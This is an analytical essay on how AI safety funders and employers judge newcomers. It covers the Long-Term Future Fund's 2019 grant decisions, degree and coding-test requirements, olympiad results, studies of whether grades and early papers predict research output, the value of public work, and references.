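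Open Philanthropy had looked for such a reviewer before and failed to find one, so it seems right to discount this reviewer's opinion somewhat. The reviewer's standing also mattered, because it gave Open Philanthropy's staff a way to judge MIRI's work. They could check what other machine learning researchers thought of the reviewer far more easily than they could check the mathematics. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years.

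### The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round

Few individual applicants can expect close to this much attention. In early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, who were volunteers with other jobs, had about a month to consider almost 100 applications. They recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, about 73% of it for individuals and small projects. Four of the managers, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, explained the choices in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019).

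The managers first scored the applications from −5 to +5, mostly independently. They then discussed every proposal that at least one of them liked, spoke to some applicants and contacted referees. Some managers felt that this favoured grants everyone thought vaguely good over grants that someone was excited about. Halfway through, they switched to a system in which each manager could allocate 15% of the budget to grants that no other manager vetoed, and could make suggestions for a further 45%. The new system added only one grant and removed only one, perhaps because the same people were still working from the same information.

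One of the grants, for $30,000, went to Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student working on how to stop AI systems from having large unintended effects on their surroundings. Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, admired the working habits he saw in Turner's public writing. Turner had posted reviews of the mathematics textbooks he was studying, asked for feedback early and begun working on open problems before finishing the usual background reading. But Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to solve the central problems. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and said he probably wouldn't have done so otherwise.

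Zhu's explanation for giving $30,000 to David Girardo, an independent researcher, was much shorter. He found Girardo's research directions very promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked, and a MIRI researcher had recommended the grant. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for grants to two other independent researchers, one of whom had co-founded a company with him. Conversations like these can be good evidence, but nobody else can check them. The fund planned to have MIRI researchers assess all three people's work, although three years earlier Open Philanthropy had struggled to find people who could assess MIRI's own work.

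Tegan McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, when she received $30,000 for independent research on forecasting. Habryka had read a little of her work and found it thorough, but he said he recommended the grant for other reasons. She had been part of the community for several years, and he thought it would take less to help someone people already trusted find the right position than to start again with a stranger. He also wanted good researchers to have enough savings to look for a suitable job without rushing. If she applied again in six months, he intended to spend much more time evaluating her research.

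Habryka was more hesitant about a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. He disclosed this and acknowledged that he hadn't seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgement and competence. His reasons for supporting the grant were his own impression of Flexman, the impressions of other people he had talked to, and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who wanted to work with Flexman. He also thought the grant was very unlikely to do significant harm.

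How thoroughly funders checked an applicant depended partly on the size of the grant. The smallest grant, $10,000, went to Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. Habryka was less confident about it than about any other grant he had recommended. He hadn't seen clear evidence of Lummis's judgement and said he would have arranged to talk in person if he'd had slightly more time. But he was comfortable with fewer checks because the grant was small and seemed unlikely to cause serious harm. This was sensible, since a few more hours of a manager's time can cost a noticeable fraction of $10,000.

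The managers also relied on other funders. One applicant, Jacob L., needed $27,000 because of logistical problems with earlier grants, and Habryka didn't assess the project in detail because two other organisations had already done so. Among his reasons for a $50,000 grant to MIRI, Habryka gave its backing from trusted supporters, including Open Philanthropy, as well as his own high opinion of logical induction and of MIRI's staff. But a list of funders would not show that Open Philanthropy had supported MIRI while remaining sceptical of its research, and had meant part of its first grant as payment for MIRI's time. In 2012, Karnofsky had been more careful about Thiel's and Kurzweil's support, and had considered whether they might be supporting the institute for reasons unrelated to its main argument.

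### A good plan from an unknown applicant

When a reader asked why the fund had rejected other projects, Habryka gave several common reasons. Some applicants hadn't considered how their project might do harm, some had ambitious goals and hardly any resources, and some had a record of work that he thought wasn't good enough. He couldn't understand some proposals at all. In other cases, he wrote, the plan seemed good but he "had no way of assessing the applicant" without spending a lot of time he didn't have. He thought this was probably why so many of the grants had gone to people the managers already knew.

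The reader called this understandable but very unfortunate, and said that living near a grantmaker or otherwise knowing one shouldn't be a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never directly interacted with the recipients of about six of the 14 grants he had written up. He said it mattered more whether people he trusted could vouch for the applicant, or whether the applicant had shown good judgement in public discussions, for instance on LessWrong. One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen. Habryka had exchanged emails with Cowen only once, but gave the referral some weight because he thought well of Cowen's writing and grantmaking. He would have given it more if he had known how selective Cowen was with referrals. He said he often found it very hard to judge the competence of applicants who had neither a connection nor a public record.

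This answers part of the criticism, because a stranger can build a public record without moving. But that takes time, and it is easier to show good judgement on a forum if you already know what its readers value. Another commenter worried that the system encouraged people to live in expensive cities even when they could do their research anywhere, but could see why grantmakers would like it, since evaluating applications is tiring and talking to people at parties is fun.

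Someone else objected that the fund shouldn't appoint managers who lacked the time to vet people they didn't know, and suggested judging proposals blind if that couldn't be avoided. Habryka didn't think the managers could make good decisions from proposals alone. He estimated that vetting an unknown applicant with a demanding plan took at least five and often ten extra hours of interviews, references and analysis. Without this work, he thought, the average grant would do more harm than good. If half of the 100 applications had passed a first screen, the extra work would have taken 250 to 500 hours, or roughly two people working full-time for the month.

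The critic thought this would be a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million. Another commenter derived a rate of $85 an hour from Habryka's estimate of administrative costs. At that rate, the work would have cost about $21,000 to $43,000, or 2% to 5% of the money granted. That is a modest expense if it helps the fund find even one or two excellent people whom nobody on the committee knows.

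### Full-time grantmakers or part-time experts

Habryka thought the main obstacle to hiring full-time managers was a shortage of suitable people rather than the cost. Very few people had a record of good judgement about the long-term future, and most of them already had full-time jobs, often in leadership positions. He expected the quality of the fund's decisions to fall sharply if it insisted on full-time managers. The critic replied that if nobody qualified would take the job, perhaps it didn't pay enough or the community didn't value it enough, and perhaps the fund shouldn't be distributing so much money.

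They disagreed about which parts of grantmaking require expertise in the field. An experienced grantmaker from elsewhere could interview referees, check an applicant's employment history and notice when someone hadn't delivered on an earlier grant. Deciding whether Turner's approach to side effects was promising required a specialist, and even Habryka deferred to others on that. One commenter suggested spending about 5% of the fund's money on staff to handle administration, ask applicants follow-up questions and remove clearly unsuitable applications. Habryka had considered hiring a part-time assistant to do interviews and background research, but he wasn't sure who would manage them or whether the benefit would justify the salary.

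He also pointed out that the fund compared well with other funders in staff time per dollar. By his estimate, Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million of grants a year. This is a fair defence, but the comparison somewhat favours the fund, because a $5 million grant to an established institute may take no more work than a $20,000 grant to a stranger. Funders who support individuals should therefore expect to spend more time per dollar.

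Administrative costs also affected who could apply. Habryka estimated that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handled the fund's payments, spent about $2,000 in staff time on each grant, so the fund didn't make grants below $10,000. One commenter objected that a $5,000 grant could do $50,000 worth of good, and that the minimum gave people a reason to ask for more than they needed. A typical BlueDot rapid grant would have been far below the fund's 2019 minimum.

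### Criticism from donors and the public

The level of detail in these explanations led to a long argument among readers. One commenter reviewed the discussion and found that several people had objected to four of the 23 grants, worth $138,000 in total. Two of the four were $20,000 grants to individuals without a specific project, and seemed to rest on a manager's personal confidence in them. The commenter replied that donors had set up the fund partly to support unusual people and projects that larger funders would miss, and that 20 of the 23 grants were of this kind. This shows that the fund was supporting the kinds of people and projects it was meant to, but not that the managers picked the right ones. The commenter thought the most useful suggestion in the discussion was for the fund to check later how its grantees had done and publish what it learned.

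Other readers worried that the criticism would make funders less open. Habryka had to defend his reasoning about named people publicly, and some of the comments were rude. A few readers thought this would discourage people from becoming grantmakers or publishing their reasons, and would make applicants less willing to let funders discuss them in public. Less openness would hurt newcomers in particular, because published reasons are one of the few ways people without connections can learn what funders look for.

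The same discussion also covered the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave people free accommodation for up to two years while they worked on projects. One commenter argued that the hotel was in effect a grantmaker and should check its guests more carefully, since people with harmful projects might be especially likely to apply. Habryka disagreed. He thought people would take more intellectual risks, including criticising powerful people and institutions, if they knew they could fall back on cheap housing, and that strict vetting would undermine this. He thought vetting would avoid the problem only if it rarely turned away good people and potential guests could see that, and that such a process would cost too much. The commenter settled for gradual improvements, with a bar considerably lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's.

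## What do degrees, test scores and competition results tell an evaluator?

Applicants who know nobody in AI safety can still offer an evaluator a degree, a test score or a prize. A degree shows that someone finished a course or a thesis, and a competition result that they solved set problems. But evaluators want to know whether an applicant will do good research on a question nobody has answered yet.

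### What employers require in 2026

A PhD resembles a research job more than a bachelor's degree does, because the candidate has spent years on one research problem and satisfied examiners at the end. In machine learning, most people with a PhD also have papers, so a strict PhD requirement would exclude most candidates who have not published.

Few of the safety jobs advertised in 2026 had a strict degree requirement. Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience for its full-time jobs, but does not require this of its fellows. Google DeepMind's requirements depend on the job. In June, DeepMind (2026) advertised for a research scientist to work on AI systems that escape human control, and did not ask for a PhD. For a senior safety post the same month, it asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and at least one publication.

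| Job | Minimum education | Other minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellow | No degree requirement | No machine learning experience or papers needed |
| Anthropic, full-time | Bachelor's degree or equivalent | Experience depends on the level of the job |
| DeepMind research engineer | Bachelor's degree or equivalent | Three years in software or machine learning; work with research teams |
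| DeepMind research scientist, loss of control | Bachelor's degree or equivalent | Two years in engineering; experience in frontier AI development and frontier model risk |
| DeepMind senior staff research scientist | PhD or equivalent | Six years in machine learning and language modelling; at least one publication |

A lower degree requirement doesn't necessarily make a job easier for newcomers to get. Someone who has just finished a mathematics PhD would easily meet the degree requirement for the loss of control job, but probably wouldn't have worked in frontier AI development.

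About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs and about half had no earlier machine learning experience, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*. Some never went to college. The share with PhDs doesn't show how much a PhD helps, because that also depends on how many applicants have one. If 20% of applicants had PhDs, those with PhDs would be four times as likely as the others to be hired, but if 60% did, they would be only two-thirds as likely. Anthropic advises applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

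### The argument over DeepMind's PhD requirement

In an early 2020s online forum discussion about whether AI safety teams would hire self-taught engineers, one person said that Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team had all done so, but that DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and now leads its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, didn't know where this reputation came from. He thought DeepMind would be happy to hire a self-taught research engineer, though probably not a self-taught research scientist.

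Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that DeepMind didn't hire research scientists without PhDs, and that it restricted its research engineers more than other employers did. Shah said the claim about PhDs was basically true, although the formal requirement allowed equivalent practical experience. He disagreed about research engineers and said he could name two who were leading safety projects. Most project leaders had PhDs, but he thought this was because people with PhDs were usually better at leading research. He expected the same pattern if he assigned roles purely on ability.

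Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind, knew research engineers there who had found it difficult to lead projects. Her own bad experiences at DeepMind were ostensibly about not having a PhD, but she said a lack of research ability could also explain them. She also knew of people without an undergraduate degree whom OpenAI or Anthropic had hired. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that DeepMind could let some engineers lead projects and still be more restrictive than OpenAI, which did not officially distinguish engineers from researchers.

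Comparing how the projects turned out would be more informative than counting their leaders, which can't settle this argument because both sides expected most leaders to have PhDs. If DeepMind held people without PhDs to a higher standard before letting them lead, the projects they led should have been better than average.

The team advertised separate jobs for research scientists and research engineers in Shah's February 2025 hiring post, but has since relaxed the distinction. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that they weren't looking for one "type" of person and thought of everyone as a member of technical staff, though some would do more engineering and others more science.

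A PhD may still help, because the team reads CVs before it interviews anyone. In the earlier discussion, Shah acknowledged that self-taught engineers might be losing out at this stage, before they could show what they knew. Farquhar and Shah now encourage applicants to add a paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job. They say this is especially important for people whose previous jobs don't show an interest in extreme risks from AI.

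### What a timed coding test measures

Automated tests let an evaluator compare thousands of programmers without reading their code. MATS has used one from CodeSignal, a company that sells coding tests to employers. CodeSignal's general test gives candidates 70 minutes to answer four questions. According to *General Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (Sahakyan and Sloyan, 2019), the first question takes five to ten lines of code, while the fourth requires an efficient algorithm.

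In one sample question, the candidate gets a list of up to 100,000 different whole numbers and must count the pairs that add up to a power of two, such as 4 or 8. A number may pair with itself. Checking every pair would take about 5 billion additions. The sample solution goes through the list once and records each number. For each new number, it calculates the partner needed to reach each of 21 powers of two and looks up whether that partner has already appeared. This takes about 2.1 million look-ups, so the program finishes quickly.

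CodeSignal's software runs each answer on a set of test cases and counts how many it passes. Every test case has the same weight, and the total becomes a score between 200 and 600. Someone who fully solves only the first two questions gets 396, and someone who solves the first three gets 496. Speed doesn't count directly, but faster candidates have time to solve more.

CodeSignal chose the topics by reviewing course outlines, common interview questions and a popular programming forum, and then consulting engineering managers. This is a good reason to think the test covers things software engineers need to know. CodeSignal would have to track people's performance at work to find out whether those who score 550 do better work than those who score 450.

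CodeSignal's *General Coding Assessment* advises employers to establish what a job requires and then decide on the minimum acceptable score. *What is a Coding Score*, also from CodeSignal, tells them not to base hiring decisions on the separate ratings for each skill. Everyone near the top can program, so a fellowship that sets a much higher pass mark just to shorten a list of two thousand applicants may be selecting largely for speed or for practice with this kind of puzzle.

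CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) describes a test for experienced engineers that avoids complex algorithms. Candidates have 90 minutes to build one project in four stages. In the sample project, they write a simple file storage system, add a search function, make files expire after a set time, and add a way to restore the system to an earlier state. A careless design at the start makes the later stages much harder. This test is closer to experimental safety research than a test of complex algorithms would be, because researchers also keep changing the same code as results come in, but candidates still don't have to decide what to build.

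Farquhar and Shah don't use coding puzzles, and say their short screening interview deliberately doesn't reward lots of practice. They let candidates use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and expect most who don't to fail. Anthropic watches candidates write code live and lets them look things up.

### Why funders look for olympiad contestants

Mathematics and informatics olympiads are competitions for school students. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems they haven't seen before. Informatics contestants write programs, which a computer scores on test cases. The results are public and hard to fake, and they identify talented people several years before those people could earn a degree. Such early evidence appeals to funders who think AI safety needs new theory that few people can produce.

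The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round included $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give olympiad medallists copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel about scientific thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The grant was meant to cover about 650 students at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in 2019 and the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2020, or roughly $43 each. Oliver Habryka thought that olympiads selected strongly for intelligence and, to a lesser extent, conscientiousness and creativity. He also liked that the students were young enough to change their plans, since many hadn't yet chosen a university.

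The 2020 olympiad moved online because of the pandemic, so most of the books could not be handed out there as planned. Even if every student had received one, the fund would have had trouble measuring the effect, because many medallists go into research anyway. If it had given books to a random half of the 650 students, and this had doubled the share who later worked on AI safety from 1% to 2%, it would have been comparing about three people with about six or seven, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

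Olympiad results are probably better evidence of ability in theoretical research than in experimental work, but a medal is little evidence of research taste, which matters in both. Contestants know that each problem has a solution that a good student can find within hours. Researchers have to choose their own problems and may spend months on one that turns out to be impossible or unimportant. The lack of a medal is even weaker evidence, since many talented students attend schools that don't prepare anyone for olympiads.

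### Do grades and test scores predict research output?

Graduate schools have more data on this than AI safety programmes do, because they admit many students and can count their papers years later. In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O’Connell and Cook (2017) compared 280 students who entered a biomedical PhD programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010 by how many papers they published as first author. In biomedicine, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. Fifty students had at least three first-author papers, 151 had one or two, and 79 had none.

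Only the ratings from referees differed significantly between the more and less productive students. The more productive students had not entered with significantly better undergraduate grades or scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate school applicants. They had no more months of earlier research experience, and the staff who interviewed them had not rated them more highly.

The programme made offers to only 220 to 250 of about 1,300 applicants a year, which could have narrowed the range of test scores enough to hide a real effect. But the students' scores still varied a lot. Their percentile ranks on the mathematical part of the GRE had a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 29 for all test takers. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with research output among all test takers, the correlation among these students would be about 0.19, and a study of 280 people would detect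 it almost nine times out of ten. A correlation of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.12, and the study would miss it about half the time.

The result is therefore evidence against a strong link between test scores and research output, but a weak link remains quite possible. The calculation is rough because the programme didn't select students on this score alone.

Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) found in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* that GRE scores didn't help predict which Vanderbilt University students would finish their PhD, publish more first-author papers or win an individual grant.

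*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several measures predict outcomes better together than separately. It used data on 4,659 graduates of 80 MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. A statistical model learned from 70% of the graduates how grades, admission test scores, age and other details related to later outcomes, and was then tested on the other 30%. It couldn't reliably predict who would finish within eight years, go on to work somewhere suited to research, or spend at least half their time on research.

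Brass and colleagues counted a prediction as acceptable only if its AUC was at least 0.70. For a single bell-shaped measure to reach this, the successful group would have to score about 0.74 standard deviations higher than the rest on average. Even if grades fall short of this standard, they could still improve a programme's choices when thousands of people apply.

They also studied 593 students at two universities, 70 of whom left without completing both degrees. The admissions committees had given each student an overall score based on the application and interviews, but adding this score to the model didn't help predict who would leave. Range restriction may be part of the reason.

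Many applicants to these programmes now spend a year or more working in research after college. The share of new students who took such a gap rose from about half to more than three-quarters in a decade, and over 70% of programme directors thought the gap definitely or probably predicted who would finish. Brass and colleagues found that the length of the gap did not predict whether students finished or whether they later worked somewhere suited to research. Applicants may be spending this time on a signal that gives the programmes little information, as in Spence's model. But people who got in without a gap may have been unusually strong in other ways, which would make the extra experience look less useful than it was.

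### Do early papers predict later ones?

Evaluators who prefer applicants with publications assume that people who have published will keep publishing. *Can a Resident's Publication Record Predict Fellowship Publications?* (Prasad, Rho and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 307 American doctors who had won places in specialist training. The study counted each doctor's papers at around the time of application and checked whether the doctor published anything three to seven years later.

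| Papers at application | Doctors | Published later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 34% |
| 1 | 72 | 43% |
| 2 | 41 | 44% |
| 3 or 4 | 39 | 46% |
| 5 or more | 24 | 63% |

Doctors with more papers were more likely to publish later, but the prediction was weak (an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). If the training programmes had rejected everyone without a paper, they would have lost 44 of the 126 doctors who later published. More than half of the doctors they kept would not have published in that period.

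All 307 doctors had already won a place, so early papers might have been a better guide among all applicants. Prasad and colleagues also cite a study of urologists that found a correlation of 0.5 between how many papers they published during hospital training and how many they published afterwards.

Leading a paper may matter more than contributing to one. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* (Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues, 2018) traced 363 people with biomedical PhDs from the University of Colorado, 40 of whom had become professors at universities that award PhDs. The professors had published an average of 2.25 first-author papers as students, compared with 1.63 for the others. The two groups had about the same number of papers on which someone else was first author.

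Even so, adding first-author papers to a model that already included sex and time since graduation raised its accuracy only from 69% to 73%. Universities also look at publication lists when they appoint professors, so the link may partly reflect what hiring committees reward rather than who does the best research. Brass and colleagues looked at a broader range of research careers, including industry and government, and found that papers from the PhD didn't help predict who would enter these careers, but that test included only 255 graduates.

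These results are hard to apply directly to AI safety because the field differs from biomedicine. A fellow may finish a paper in a few months, while a biology student can depend for years on a supervisor's laboratory and funding. Range restriction is also likely to be more severe in AI safety, since MATS accepts a much smaller share of its applicants than North Carolina, which made offers to 17% to 19% of its applicants. But a missing publication record is probably even weaker evidence against a newcomer to AI safety than it was against the doctors. The doctors had opportunities to publish because they trained at major research hospitals, whereas a software engineer may have worked for years at a company where nobody writes papers.

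## What can public code, essays and independent projects show?

A software engineer whose employer never publishes papers can still put code or an essay online in their own time. Evaluators can inspect this work themselves instead of trusting an examiner. It also usually takes enough effort to give them some idea of how persistent the person is. The choice of project can also be evidence of good or bad research taste, for example when someone spends a month checking whether a well-known result holds for a newer AI model.

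### What employers ask for

Anthropic advises candidates to put independent work at the top of their résumés. It gave similar advice in an earlier version of its careers page, *Join the team*, under the heading "We value direct evidence of ability". In an advertisement for interpretability researchers, Anthropic asks for people who like writing up their results even when an experiment finds nothing. For a job building software tools, it wants a record of making applications that people use, and it mentions open-source tools among the things strong candidates may have built.

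The careers organisation 80,000 Hours heard similar preferences from other employers. For its *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people running AI safety organisations whom they planned to hire, how people could prepare for a job, and which qualities were hardest to find. Respondents strongly emphasised working in public, through projects, essays, comments, videos or useful tools. Employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable, and public work is one of the best ways to find out.

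In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025), Barnes doesn't report how many people he and Todd contacted, the exact questions, or how many of the 38 gave this advice. He calls the respondents hiring managers, but someone who runs an organisation may not read its applications. The survey also covered jobs outside research. Employers found it hardest to recruit excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, and a blog would do little to prove most of those qualities.

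BlueDot interviewed more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted people with a strong track record, which could come from years of work or "a few impressive projects". But BlueDot's example of a research lead is a recognised expert with publications, so a few projects probably won't be enough for a senior research job.

### What a reader can check

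Open-source contributions come with an unusually detailed record. When someone proposes a change to a shared research tool, the maintainers usually review it in public and decide whether to accept it. An evaluator can see which lines the person submitted, how they responded to requests for changes, and whether they came back months later to fix a bug. Acceptance is also some evidence of quality, because the maintainers will be responsible for the code afterwards.

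The commit history, which lists each saved change with its date, is less informative about effort. Ten changes on one day could be an hour's work or the tidied-up result of a month's work. An evaluator also can't see whether a friend or an AI system wrote the code. Still, a contribution can be valuable even if it doesn't lead to a job. One regrantor on Manifund gave $13,000 to help maintain TransformerLens, a popular library for studying the internals of language models.

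An evaluator can compare a replication's result with the published one, and check whether the candidate tested the method against a simpler alternative, repeated the experiment, and showed typical examples instead of the most flattering ones. The evaluator usually can't see how many failed attempts the candidate left out or how much the original researchers helped. If the results don't match, the original paper may be wrong or the replication may have a bug, and finding out why is a good test of research skill.

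Matthew Rahtz replicated a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on training an AI system from human feedback. He did it as a side project because he had seen people recommend replication as a way to get better at machine learning. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, he wrote that it was fun but not quite what he had expected. An account like this can help an evaluator see how someone deals with surprises, which finished code rarely shows.

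Essays and forum posts let an evaluator follow a person's reasoning, and the comments show how the author handles criticism. An author who concedes a good objection and corrects the post is doing what researchers regularly need to do. But readers can't tell who suggested the idea or how heavily someone else edited the draft.

Hackathons, where people build something in a day or a few days, limit how long the work could have taken. But a team's entry may not show who did what, and some people arrive with half the project finished. In an unusually open post about one of its hackathon projects, Sid Black's team at the UK AI Security Institute began by explaining that most experiments took two or three days and that AI wrote much of the code. Newcomers have less reason to volunteer such details, since they may worry that doing so will make their work look less impressive.

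A prize competition gives entrants a qualified reader, whom an unknown blogger might never find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to get an AI model to answer simple questions honestly when it has the information to do so. Others can show that a proposal is wrong by describing a situation in which it would fail. ARC's hiring page in early 2022 pointed applicants to its report on the same problem, so entering the competition was also good preparation for applying. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people entered the first round and eight shared $70,000. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund later spent $72,000 on a research and networking retreat for winners.

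A prize-winning idea may owe a lot to someone other than the winner. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the winner of an earlier prize estimated that a comment by Scott Viteri had doubled their chance of thinking of their idea, and said they had suggested giving him a quarter of the money. An evaluator who saw only the list of winners would not have known about his contribution.

### Three people whose public work led to money

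Steven Byrnes was a physicist in Boston when he took up AI safety as a hobby in 2019. He wrote posts and comments on LessWrong in the little time he had outside a full-time job and caring for two young children, as he recalls in *Changing the world through slack and hobbies*. He had considered looking for AI safety work at his existing job but thinks he did much better by following his own interests, which led him to teach himself neuroscience. Byrnes then received a grant to work on AI safety full-time for a year. In the announcement, he introduced himself as someone readers might know from his posts and comments.

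Joseph Bloom received a $25,000 grant in July 2023, after six months of independent research, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. He described himself on his Manifund profile as one of TransformerLens's two maintainers. In a progress report on Manifund, he told his funders that some experiments had found nothing, the work had gone more slowly than expected, and neither of his two main posts had been particularly popular on LessWrong. With their agreement, he switched to sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into concepts that people can often recognise.

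Bloom later released SAE Lens, a library for this kind of research, and now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. His open-source work probably helped, but it wasn't his only advantage. He was also a MATS fellow under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page.

Gavin Leech co-wrote a survey of AI safety research in 2023 that many readers found useful. He then raised $9,000 from two Manifund regrantors for a 2024 edition, and Open Philanthropy and other donors added more. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson noted that the new edition got about half as many upvotes as the first, which he found slightly disappointing. He would still have supported the grant, and thought an update was probably less eye-catching. Leech already had a record in several other fields, so he wasn't a complete unknown.

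These cases show that public work can lead to a grant, but not how often it does. Three successes could come from 30 attempts or from 3,000. People who write for a year without success rarely publish an account of it. Byrnes quotes someone who knew of several people who had put huge amounts of time into side projects that were going nowhere. This person suspected that a serious full-time attempt would have convinced them to stop sooner. ARC's competition is more informative because the number of entrants is known, although that number leaves out anyone who worked on a proposal but never submitted it.

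You would also need to know how similar people fared without public work. If 8% of people with a substantial project get a grant within a year, compared with 6% of equally able people without one, then projects account for only a quarter of the grants that the first group gets.

Manifund chose Bloom's grant as one of six highlights from several hundred, and argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme. This can be a reasonable argument to make to donors. Manifund estimates, by comparison with start-up investing, that its $143,000 in early grants to Timaeus, a research organisation, would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all its regrantors had given away. But someone deciding whether to spend six unpaid months on a project needs to know their own chances, which one large success elsewhere doesn't improve.

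### When writing is the wrong evidence

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, began trying to move into AI safety in late 2025. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), she describes treating her paid work like a side project for six months. She volunteered for two organisations. She researched users' needs and redesigned an events page for one, and rebranded and rebuilt the other's website. She also took a course, went to events and followed the advice she received. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

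People had repeatedly told Marais to write publicly, because it would show that she cared about the field and could think clearly about its problems. She doubted that this was a good use of most people's time, especially for operations specialists. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts and thought candidates should instead demonstrate success at the work they wanted to be hired for. He made an exception for work that is hard to display, such as recruiting, where writing about how to do it may be among the better ways to show skill.

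Another commenter said that public writing mostly shows that someone has the time and skill to do it. This seems right for a web designer, whose finished websites are much better evidence. It is less convincing for researchers, who have to explain their results to others. Even in research, though, a confident writer can make a weak experiment sound important, and a careful researcher who writes badly may struggle to find readers for good work.

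Unpaid time is a problem for researchers too. Karen Maria Alston, who was also trying to enter AI safety, asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since the field depends on a fairly small group of donors. But savings don't indicate research ability, and even Byrnes, who had a salary, found the lack of time very frustrating.

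### Ten minutes or two hours

Suppose Ruth and Ivan apply for the same interpretability fellowship. Ruth has published an essay about a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. She reports 96% accuracy, and the essay has 400 upvotes. Ivan tried the same method on another model and got 71%. His post, "Replication notes, part 2", has six upvotes.

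| Applicant | Ten-minute reading | Two-hour reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Striking result, clear writing, attractive charts, many readers | Most of the false statements contain the word "not", so a program that looks only for that word gets 94%. A commenter asked about this and Ruth never replied |
| Ivan | Modest result, dull title, few readers | He compared the method with a classifier that sees only the words, which got 68%. The commit history shows that he found an error in his data and repeated everything, lowering his own result from 83% to 71% |

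An evaluator with ten minutes would probably choose Ruth, but one with two hours who is hiring for experimental work should prefer Ivan, who tried to disprove his own finding, succeeded, and reported the less exciting result. Ruth might be the better choice for a job explaining research to the public. Even after two hours, the evaluator wouldn't know whether Ivan found the error himself or a friend pointed it out, or whether the project took three weeks or five months.

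The evaluator also has to know enough to look for the word "not". A non-specialist could read for two hours and end up even more impressed by Ruth. Richardson faced this problem when reviewing the early Timaeus grants. He said he wasn't well placed to judge how likely the research was to succeed, and gave weight to endorsements from two researchers he respected.

Upvotes and citations are poor substitutes for a qualified reader. As a graduate student, Byrnes worked on two physics papers that now have about 1,400 and 500 citations, but he thinks the projects had no chance of leading to better practical solar cells. He also published some simulation code in his free time, and researchers at two or more solar companies have used it.

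Spending ten minutes reading the work of each of MATS's 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 would take about 367 hours, while two hours each would take 4,406, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A programme could spend two hours each on only a shortlist of 100, which would take 200 hours, but Ivan might not make the shortlist. He could improve his chances by putting his main finding in the title, giving the 71% and 68% results in the first paragraph, and linking to the change where he corrected his data. He could do this in an hour or so, without new research.

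## How do references and fellowships vouch for newcomers?

Someone who had worked alongside Ivan for three months would know whether he found the error in his data himself and how long the project really took. An evaluator who trusts that colleague can learn this in a short phone call. Newcomers rarely have such a colleague, and much of a fellowship's value comes from giving them one.

### What a referee knows

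A referee has watched the candidate work for months, including the bad weeks that an application usually leaves out. A mentor who has supervised 20 newcomers can also compare the candidate with the other 19. And unlike the job applicants in Spence's account, the referee has a reputation for honesty to protect. A senior researcher may recommend several people a year to the same few organisations, so a glowing reference for someone who turns out badly will make the next one less persuasive.

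Recommendations are less informative when the referee gives them freely. Suppose 10% of applicants would succeed, and one referee strongly recommends 60% of those who would succeed and 10% of the others. A strong recommendation raises an applicant's estimated chance of success from 10% to 40%. If another referee strongly recommends 95% of those who would succeed and 90% of the others, the estimate rises only to about 10.5%. If the two letters were identical, only an evaluator who knew the referees could tell which deserved more weight.

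The 23 people John Teichman interviewed in late 2025 said they strongly preferred referees whose standards they knew. In his report for MATS, Teichman calls direct collaboration with such a "calibrated reference" the "dominant hiring signal". Organisations learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic letters counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

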